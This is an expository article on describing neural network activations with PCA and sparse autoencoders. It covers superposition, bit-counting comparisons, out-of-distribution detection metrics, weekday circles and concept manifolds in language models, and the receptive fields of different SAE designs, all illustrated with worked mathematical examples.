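# Sparse dictionaries and low-dimensional models of neural network activations

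## Two ways to describe an activation

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list that one layer computes for one token of text (a word or part of a word) or for one image is called an *activation*. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 numbers, and larger models use several thousand. Anything the network has computed about its input by that layer, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a photograph, must be encoded in those numbers, because the later layers compute only from activations.

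Reading an activation's coordinates one by one seldom works, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. Nobody can take in all 768 at once either. Researchers therefore fit a simpler model to a large sample of activations and read that model's coordinates instead. A *low-dimensional model* describes every activation with the same few coordinates. A *sparse dictionary* contains thousands of directions and uses a few of them for each activation, with the selection depending on the input. Both discard part of the activation. Models differ in how much they discard, how readable the rest is, and how well they reveal that an input is unlike their training data, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

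### A few coordinates, always in use

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ numbers and $\mu$ for the average activation. Principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, finds the $r$ perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Put those directions, each of length one, side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$. The description of $x$ is then a vector $y$ of $r$ coordinates, and the model rebuilds the activation from it:

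$$y = U^\top(x-\mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + Uy.$$

The loss is the average squared *reconstruction error*, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, and no other choice of $r$ directions makes it smaller. To find these directions, one computes the covariance matrix of the activations and takes the $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the eigenvectors, so the model keeps $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r$ of the variance and loses the rest. All the reconstructions lie in one *subspace*, the flat set of points reachable from the mean by combining the $r$ directions.

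An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that turns the input into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that if the code has far fewer entries than the input, the autoencoder works much like PCA with as many components as the code has entries. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the match is exact. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, write the loss as $\lVert X - W_2W_1X\rVert^2$, where the columns of $X$ are the data with their mean removed, $W_1$ is the encoder and $W_2$ is the decoder. This loss is smallest when $W_2W_1$ is the projection onto the PCA subspace.

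PCA depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, which measures how pairs of coordinates vary together. It is therefore unaffected by the edges and lines in photographs, which do not show up in pairwise correlations. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed this limitation using natural scenes. The principal components of small image patches spread over the whole patch, and the first few reconstruct only a blur. Noise images with the same frequency content as the photographs but scrambled phases yield components that look identical.

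Their alternative was to ask for a code in which few coefficients do the work. The companion paper by Olshausen and Field (1996), *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, has the cleaner statement of the objective. An image $I$ is approximately a sum of basis functions $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$, and one minimises

$$E = \Big\lVert I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

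where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of coefficient $i$ and $S$ is a penalty such as $|a|$ or $\log(1+a^2)$. The first term rewards accuracy. The second makes spread-out activity expensive: with the penalty $|a|$, the coefficients $(1, 0)$ cost 1, while $(0.71, 0.71)$, a vector of the same length, costs 1.42. After training on patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest, most of the 192 basis functions had become small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that drive cells in the primary visual cortex.

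Those patches had $16 \times 16 = 256$ pixels, so the dictionary had fewer elements than each patch had pixels. A year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the case where code elements outnumber the effective dimensions of the input, which became the important case for neural networks.

### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A common working assumption is that each feature has its own direction $w_i$ and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. If the directions lined up with the individual coordinates (the neurons), one could interpret a network neuron by neuron, but often they do not. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues,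 2025) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The *superposition* hypothesis explains such neurons by proposing that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions, and that this works because only a few features are present on any one input. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. When directions are only nearly perpendicular, a feature that is present makes the features it overlaps with appear faintly present too, which is called *interference*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound showing that among 25,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least 0.036 in absolute value, where 0 means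 perpendicular and 1 means identical or opposite. An overlap of that size is small, but many of them add up if many features are present together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces this arrangement. They made synthetic inputs out of independent features and trained a tiny network to squeeze them through a narrow layer and restore them. For a purely linear network the loss behaves like

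$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2,$$

with $I_i$ the importance of feature $i$. The first term falls when the network represents a feature, the second rises when two features overlap, and the trade never favours more features than dimensions. The linear network keeps the most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would.

Adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, at the output changes the result. It removes negative interference, and a small negative bias removes weak positive interference too. With five features and two dimensions, the ReLU network still kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the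 corners of a pentagon.

In the smallest case, two independent features $f_1, f_2 \ge 0$ with equal variance are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear readout of either feature leaves half its variance unexplained. The readouts $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recover both features exactly unless both are present at once, which happens on one input in ten thousand if each is present on 1% of inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to argue that whether features can be read back depends on which readouts are allowed. In theoretical models, a single linear readout needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of features present together. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the sparsest set of features that explains the activation, needs a width that grows only in proportion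 to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

None of this proves that large networks work this way. A neuron can respond to several unrelated features because perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, even if features don't outnumber dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. The hypothesis is still a strong reason to use sparse dictionaries. If features outnumber dimensions, no set of $d$ perpendicular axes can give each feature its own axis, so one needs a dictionary with more than $d$ entries and a rule that only a few may be active at once.

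### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts that rule into practice. It is a small network with a wide code of $m$ entries, called *latents*, of which most are zero on any input. The version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b + \sum_{i\,:\,z_i>0} z_i v_i .$$

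The encoder scores all $m$ latents, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. A ReLU then ensures that no strength is negative, although the $k$ largest scores are nearly always positive. The column $v_i$ of the decoder matrix is the *dictionary direction* of latent $i$, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The offset $b$ corresponds to the mean in PCA. Training minimises only $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, since TopK already enforces sparsity.

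An older version has no TopK. Its encoder is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})$ and its loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths. This is Olshausen and Field's objective with $S(a)=|a|$, moved from pixels to activations. One difference is speed: their method solved a small optimisation problem for each image, whereas an SAE's encoder produces the code in a single pass. The penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of each strength as well as for its presence, so it pulls every active latent towards zero, and the number of active latents depends on $\lambda$ only indirectly. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at the same number of active latents.

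After training, researchers have to work out what each latent responds to, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. Shu and colleagues mention a latent from OpenAI's work on GPT-4 that fires on sentences such as a remark that one's father was not perfect. Its discoverers labelled it "humans have flaws". Such examples make SAEs attractive but call for caution, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points come close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good label is evidence about when a latent is active, but it does not establish whether the network uses that direction.

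### Dictionary size, active latents and dimension

Descriptions of SAEs involve three numbers that are easy to confuse. The dimension $d$ is the length of the activation. The dictionary size $m$ is the total number of latents, typically much larger than $d$. The number of active latents $k$ (often written $L_0$) is how many fire on one input, and it is much smaller than $d$. One open-source SAE on GPT-2 small has $d = 768$, $m = 25{,}000$ and $k$ of about 65. The largest SAE in Gao and colleagues' work has 16 million latents. The dictionary size can overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90% of latents without countermeasures, and to 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

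A sparse code has more entries than the activation, but only $k$ of them are nonzero on any single input. The reconstruction of that input combines $k$ directions and so lies on a $k$-dimensional flat piece. Inputs that activate different latents are reconstructed on different pieces, which together can span the whole space. PCA reconstructs every input on the same flat piece.

This affects how one compares the two models. Take 32 active latents out of 16,384, and 32 principal components. Both descriptions contain 32 numbers. The sparse code contains something more, namely which latents are active. Naming one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, so naming 32 in order takes 448. The order carries no information, and removing it saves $\log_2(32!) \approx 118$ bits:

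$$\log_2\binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 \text{ bits}.$$

Principal components need no such list, because they are always the same 32. At 7 bits each, the 32 strengths take 224 bits, less than the 330 bits needed to specify which latents are active. At 8 bits per principal coordinate (the extra bit stores the sign), the full sparse code takes as much room as about 69 principal components. The figure of 330 bits assumes that all selections of latents are equally likely. Real latents differ greatly in how often they fire, and an encoding that exploited this would need fewer bits. It would still need many, so comparing 32 latents with 32 components lets the SAE use more bits.

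One can treat the whole matter as a problem of sending messages, with the decoder known to both sides. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) takes the number of active latents as the cost of the message and the reconstruction error as its distortion. That measure ignores $m$, so a wider dictionary looks free. Gao and colleagues noted that it is not, since a larger choice of latents loosens the bottleneck and makes a low error easier to reach. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits instead, with the upper bound

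$$k\,(B + \log_2 m),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per strength. For the GPT-2 dictionary above, with $B = 7$, this gives 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers at the same precision. The comparison flatters the SAE somewhat, since its reconstruction keeps only 93% of the variance.

Counting bits also shows why the sparsest code need not be the best. A large enough dictionary could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct everything with $k=1$. Such a code is a lookup table, which Gao and colleagues dismiss as structureless. By the formula, it would need about 2,000 bits per token for GPT-2, more than the ordinary SAE. (*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993, which comes from multiplying $B$ by $\log_2 m$ instead of adding them; the ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits after the correction.) Ayonrinde and colleagues saw the same pattern in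 SAEs trained on handwritten digits and matched for reconstruction error. Very sparse, wide dictionaries learned whole digits, close to copies of the training images, while dense, narrow ones learned small fragments or patterns like principal components. The SAE with the shortest description lay between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

### Three vectors in a plane

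A small example shows where the two models part ways. Suppose that every activation is one of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart and equally common:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use these vectors to represent red, green and blue with two numbers. The mean is zero, and the average squared length is 1, so the total variance is 1. The covariance matrix is

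$$\tfrac13\left(w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top + w_3w_3^\top\right) = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac32\, I = \tfrac12 I .$$

The variance is thus one half in every direction of the plane, so one principal component keeps half of the total variance whichever way it points. A component along $w_1$ reconstructs red perfectly but maps green and blue to the same point, $(-\tfrac12, 0)$. A component along the vertical axis separates green from blue but maps red to zero. The average squared error is $\tfrac12$ in both cases.

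A sparse dictionary with the three vectors as its directions and one active latent makes no error. The encoder can simply take the inner product of the activation with each direction and apply a ReLU. For red, the inner products are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the ReLU removes the negative interference to give the correct code, $(1, 0, 0)$. Here $d=2$, $m=3$ and $k=1$, and specifying which latent is active takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits.

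Whether this succeeds depends on how sparse the data is. If red and green are both present at full strength, their sum points exactly away from blue, and the best single latent recovers only a quarter of its squared length. Two active latents recover the sum exactly. If all three colours may be present, no decoder can always recover their strengths, because a dark red with strengths $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ and a salmon pink with strengths $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ give the same point in the plane. If at most two colours are present, the point determines the strengths uniquely. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove more general versions for features that are either on or off. They assume that the feature directions are spread evenly enough. If features switch on at random and the expected number of active features is up to the order of $d/\log m$, inner products followed by a ReLU find the active features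 with high probability. For this to work on every possible combination, the number of active features has to stay around $\sqrt{d}$.

The ranking would reverse if the activations were spread evenly around the plane, with the plane inside a 768-dimensional space. Two principal components would reconstruct all of the activations, while the three-direction code with one active latent would keep about 71% of the variance. PCA gives the same result for the even spread as for the three points if their covariances match. This is a two-dimensional version of the problem Olshausen and Field had with photographs and noise. Activations for concepts such as the days of the week lie on a curve, so they match neither the three points nor the even spread.

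### What the axes mean

PCA determines its subspace well and its axes less well, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to read the coordinates. The reconstruction loss by itself says nothing about axes. In a linear autoencoder one can multiply the encoder by any invertible matrix $G$ and the decoder by its inverse, and every reconstruction stays the same:

$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1) = W_2W_1.$$

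Kunin and colleagues conclude that such an autoencoder learns the principal subspace but cannot learn the principal directions, because its solution is determined only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix. With a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the solution is determined up to a rotation or reflection, and a standard matrix decomposition of the decoder then recovers the directions.

PCA itself uses the convention that axes are perpendicular and ordered by variance. If the variances all differ, this determines the axes up to their signs. If some are equal, any rotation among those axes satisfies the convention equally well, as Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) explain in *σ-PCA*. The three-vector example has equal variance in all directions, so it has no preferred axis.

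Even a unique principal axis may not correspond to anything in the network. Suppose that "cat" and "car" are independent, equally common features whose directions are 60 degrees apart. The variance along the first principal axis is then three times the variance along the second, so the axes are unique. The first axis points along cat plus car, and the second along cat minus car. Elhage and colleagues use these combinations as examples of what look like mixtures of features rather than features. PCA returns the mixtures because its axes must be perpendicular and the features' directions are not.

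Sparsity partly constrains the choice of axes. If the three-vector dictionary is rotated by 10 degrees, each activation loses 3% of its squared length unless a second latent becomes active. A PCA that keeps both dimensions of the plane can rotate its axes without increasing the error. SAE training therefore favours directions that match the clusters in the data. Whether those directions are the network's own features is an empirical question, and the lookup table shows that a small error and few active latents are not enough to answer it.

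### Recognising and classifying unfamiliar inputs

Once fitted to one body of data, either model will also receive inputs from other sources, called *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs. An input is near-OOD if it closely resembles the original data and far-OOD if it clearly does not. For a classifier trained on photographs of dog breeds, a photograph of a wolf is near-OOD and a page of handwriting is far-OOD.

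A simple way to measure unfamiliarity is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the familiar data. In principal coordinates it becomes $D^2 = \sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, which counts each deviation in units of the usual spread along that axis. If the familiar data have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a point 10 units out along the first has distance 1, and a point 10 units out along the second has distance 10. The directions with the least variance thus weigh the most, and these are the ones that PCA drops. An input that departs from the familiar data only along dropped directions looks normal in the remaining coordinates. Its oddity ends up in the reconstruction error, which can itself serve as an alarm.

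A detector of this kind gives each input a score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. *FPR95* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

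Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. If a detector scores nine in ten unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one and the rest below every familiar one, its AUROC is 0.9 and its FPR95 is 10%. If the familiar and unfamiliar scores instead follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 43%.

Detecting an unfamiliar input is a different task from classifying it correctly. If a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a pencil sketch of a cat, it should answer "cat", while a detector should flag the sketch as unlike the training data. A description of the activation that retains the drawing style helps the detector but may mislead the classifier, and dropping the style has the opposite effect. If the sketch shows a horse, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so only detection makes sense.

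It is not always obvious which task a published result is about, because AUROC is used for both. When the two groups are familiar and unfamiliar inputs, AUROC measures detection. When AUROC is used to evaluate a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a known property from activations, the groups might be harmful and harmless requests, all in a style absent from the probe's training data. An AUROC of 0.95 then means that the probe still usually ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but it doesn't measure whether the new style can be detected from the activations.

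## Days, colours and other concepts that lie on curves

In the three-vector example, each colour had its own direction, and a sparse dictionary recovered the colours exactly. Days of the week fit that scheme less easily because they come in a repeating order, with Monday following Sunday. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. A sparse dictionary can only add together fixed directions with non-negative strengths, so it needs several latents to represent the circle. Someone who reads those latents one at a time may not notice the circle.

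### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to find the circle. They reasoned that an SAE with just two directions in the circle's plane would need both active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training should instead produce many directions in that plane, each close to its neighbours. They therefore grouped the SAE's directions by cosine similarity (the inner product of two directions of length one), rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the result. In GPT-2 small, one of 1,000 groups contained the seven days in order around a circle. Other groups contained the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

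Engels and colleagues call a feature with several coordinates *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction might split into parts that never occur together. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the two coordinates cannot be independent.

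A network does not necessarily use a circle that appears in a plot of its activations. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether Mistral 7B uses its circle of weekdays, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which the model completed 31 out of 49 correctly. The experiment replaced an activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. Having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic, since GPT-2 also has one but completed only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly.

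Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 numbers. For each concept, they filled a template such as "They are 40 years old" with many values and ran PCA on the activations at layer 19. Ages and temperatures fell along a line, years along a helix, and about 900 colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. They call these curved, low-dimensional shapes *manifolds*, and leave open whether the strict mathematical definition applies. PCA picks up the concept, as expected, because little else varies within each template. The shape is more informative, with neighbouring points having similar meanings.

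They also tried *steering*, which means changing a network's output by altering its activations while it runs. They computed the mean activation (the centroid) for successive ranges of a concept's values, then moved an activation in small steps from one centroid to the next. The probabilities of words such as "chilly", "warm" and "hot", or of the names of the days, changed smoothly as the activation moved.

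### Whether anything lies between the days

Seven points in a ring don't by themselves show that a model represents the days of the week on a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay a little closer to Sunday than plain "Monday" did, and "very late on Monday" lay a little closer to Tuesday. This is what one would expect if position on the circle encoded time continuously.

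Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea and concluded against it. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids in Llama-3.1-8B and steered along it at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as much.

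The sharpest test used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate late–early direction, outside the plane of the ring, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day along its own direction and hardly at all along the arcs between days. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, its activation stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre of the ring rather than along the arc.

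Weekdays are the concept most likely to give this result, since there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other continuous concepts to future work. They also found smooth behaviour when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, where changes in the activation affect word probabilities fairly directly. So the smooth steering at layer 19 is weak evidence that the arcs mean anything earlier in the network.

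### Sums of points on manifolds

The usual picture, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions scaled by their strengths, has an obvious extension. Bhalla and colleagues give each concept a manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ and write an activation as

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} p_i, \qquad p_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $A$ is the small set of concepts present in the input. A sentence about a cold Tuesday would contribute one point from the temperature curve and one from the weekday circle. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin, the usual picture returns.

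Each manifold lies in some flat subspace, whose dimension $r$ can exceed the number of ways to move along the manifold. One angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle needs a plane, so $r=2$. An SAE *captures* a manifold to precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed set $S$ of at most $r$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,v_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

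The same few latents must represent every point on the manifold, with strengths $z_i$ that vary from point to point. They would then act as local coordinates, much like the components of a small PCA for a single concept.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. First, the dictionary contains $r$ directions that span the manifold's subspace. Second, the directions of the whole dictionary are close to perpendicular. If $\mu$ is the largest inner product between any two of them, ignoring sign, then

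$$\mu < \frac{1}{2r-1}.$$

Third, the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most some small $\eta$. An ideal sparse encoder then captures the manifold to a precision proportional to $\eta$. For a circle, the second condition requires $\mu < \tfrac13$, which keeps all directions at least 70 degrees apart.

Every point on the manifold has an exact code that uses only the $r$ spanning directions. The proof compares this code with the one the encoder found. The dictionary maps the difference between them to a vector no longer than $\eta$. Nearly perpendicular directions cannot cancel one another, so the difference itself must be small. Since the exact code is zero outside the group of $r$, all the encoder's strengths outside that group must be small too.

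The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right group, and it doesn't show that training would produce such a dictionary. Its ideal encoder adds one direction at a time, refits all the strengths after each addition, and allows negative strengths, whereas an SAE computes its code in a single pass and allows only nonnegative strengths.

### The circle by hand

When activations are spread evenly around a circle, two principal components lose nothing, while three evenly spaced directions with one active latent lose about 29%. More directions reduce that loss. Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and give the dictionary $n$ evenly spaced directions in its plane, still with one active latent. A point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction keeps $\cos^2\varphi$ of its squared length and loses $\sin^2\varphi$. Since $\varphi$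 runs evenly from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$, the average loss is

$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

The loss falls to 5% with eight directions, and reaching 1% takes eighteen. Each latent now responds to one arc, so together the latents tile the circle.

With a second active latent, an SAE can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. Four latents are enough if they point right, up, left and down, with encoder scores $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $-\cos\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$. At 120 degrees the scores are $-0.5$, $0.87$, $0.5$ and $-0.87$, so TopK with $k=2$ keeps up at 0.87 and left at 0.5, which add up to the original point. The SAE needs a pair of opposite latents to represent a coordinate that changes sign, because its activations can't be negative.

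This lossless code does not meet the definition of capture, which allows only two latents for a circle. It also violates the theorem's second condition, because opposite directions have an inner product of $-1$. Two latents cannot reconstruct a circle around the origin, since nonnegative strengths reach only the wedge between their directions. They can reconstruct an off-centre circle if both coordinates stay positive all the way round. The definition suits such manifolds, but for others it should allow about twice as many latents.

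An SAE still has a reason to tile the circle. A TopK SAE must represent everything in the input with a fixed number of active latents. With eight directions, using one active latent for the circle instead of two loses 5% of the circle's squared length and frees a latent for another concept. If Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, tiling loses nothing there, because seven latents, one per day, can reconstruct seven points on a circle perfectly with one active at a time. Someone reading those latents would learn the days correctly and miss only their order.

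*Dilution* lies between capture and tiling, and many redundant latents fire at every point. A diluted code for the circle might have thirty directions, with six neighbours active at once, and the active set would change gradually as the point moves. Bhalla and colleagues consider this the hardest case to interpret. The reconstruction can be excellent, but the latents neither form a small set of coordinates nor divide the circle into clean regions.

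### What trained SAEs do

To see which of these outcomes training produces, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed the 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation in the evaluation set was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such sums, with between 3 and 25 latents active. For each manifold, they then kept only about as many latents as its subspace has dimensions and measured how much of the manifold's contribution those latents could reconstruct.

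The score peaked near four active latents and fell on both sides. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired at each point (dilution). Even at the peak, the SAE could not fully capture a typical sum of four shapes. Each shape needs between one and four dimensions, 2.6 on average, so the sum needs about ten, which four active latents cannot span. The 48 manifolds together need only 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available. The benchmark therefore tests whether an SAE can separate mixtures, but without superposition, in which the manifolds would need more dimensions than are available.

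The team trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. As they added latents one by one, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions it occupies, so the SAEs did not represent it with a compact group of latents. They also plotted each latent's strength against the concept's value, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Most latents responded to a limited range of values, and the ranges overlapped. The result for years was less expected, with some latents tracking the decade and others firing every ten years, in step with the last digit. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the same team, gives an example from the temperature curve, where one end activates a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other a latent for extreme heat. Each label is accurate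 for its own part of the curve but does not indicate the rest.

Bhalla and colleagues place these SAEs in the diluted regime. The evidence is an average over manifolds and SAE designs, and it measures the size of the groups more directly than their redundancy. But it does rule out compact capture as the normal outcome, even allowing for the extra latents that nonnegative strengths require.

### Finding the groups again

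If a manifold is spread over many latents, one can try to reassemble it from which latents fire together. Simple correlation is a poor guide, because two latents may both accompany a third without having any direct connection. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if not, and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

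The $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when latents $i$ and $j$ are independent given the states of all the others. Couplings tend to be positive between latents that jointly span a manifold, and are negative between latents that detect separate regions, because those latents exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two latents belong together, so the method groups latents by $|J_{ij}|$.

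On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. The couplings formed the clearest blocks with about 8 to 16 active latents, although the reconstruction score peaked at four. On Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which orders scientific statements by how much measurement error and imprecision they involve.

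Bhalla and colleagues compared grouping methods on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, which they had selected with the help of labels. Ising couplings separated the three concepts well, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Cosine similarity did not, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekday circle. The circle calculation suggests why it could work in one case and fail in the other. With eighteen directions around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but with four they have 0, and similarity can't be used to tell that they belong together. Nine latents are a small test, and Bhalla and colleagues regard such regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

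### Which shapes each design favours

The five SAE designs divided the weekday plane differently. TopK latents split it by angle, and latents from the older design with an $\ell_1$ penalty split it along straight boundaries. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) had derived this difference from the encoders. A latent's *receptive field* is the set of activations on which it fires. A ReLU latent fires wherever a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, has the same kind of field. A TopK latent fires when its score is among the $k$ largest, which gives wedges that open outwards from a point.

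To fire for only one concept, a latent needs a receptive field that fits that concept. ReLU latents can handle weekdays arranged on a circle, because one flat cut can separate any day from the other six. But no flat cut can isolate a cluster surrounded by others. Hindupur and colleagues built such a case in two dimensions and used F1 to score how well the best latent matched each cluster. F1 is high when the latent fires on most of the cluster's points and few others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored a perfect 1 on an outlying cluster but at most 0.5 on one close to the centre, where TopK did not do well either.

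Another weakness of TopK is its fixed number of active latents. In a second experiment, five clusters in 128 dimensions occupied subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension, so no single small $k$ suited them all. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. Real concepts also differ in dimension, though less drastically. A true-or-false feature may need one dimension, a weekday two and a colour three.

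Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE without either limitation, called SpaDE. Its latents have locations $w_i$ in activation space instead of directions, and its code is

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2\big)_i .$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into nonnegative strengths that sum to 1 and sets most of them to zero. Only the latents nearest to the activation therefore fire, and how many do so can vary with the input. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its latents best matched single classes from a set of ten that included French horns and petrol pumps.

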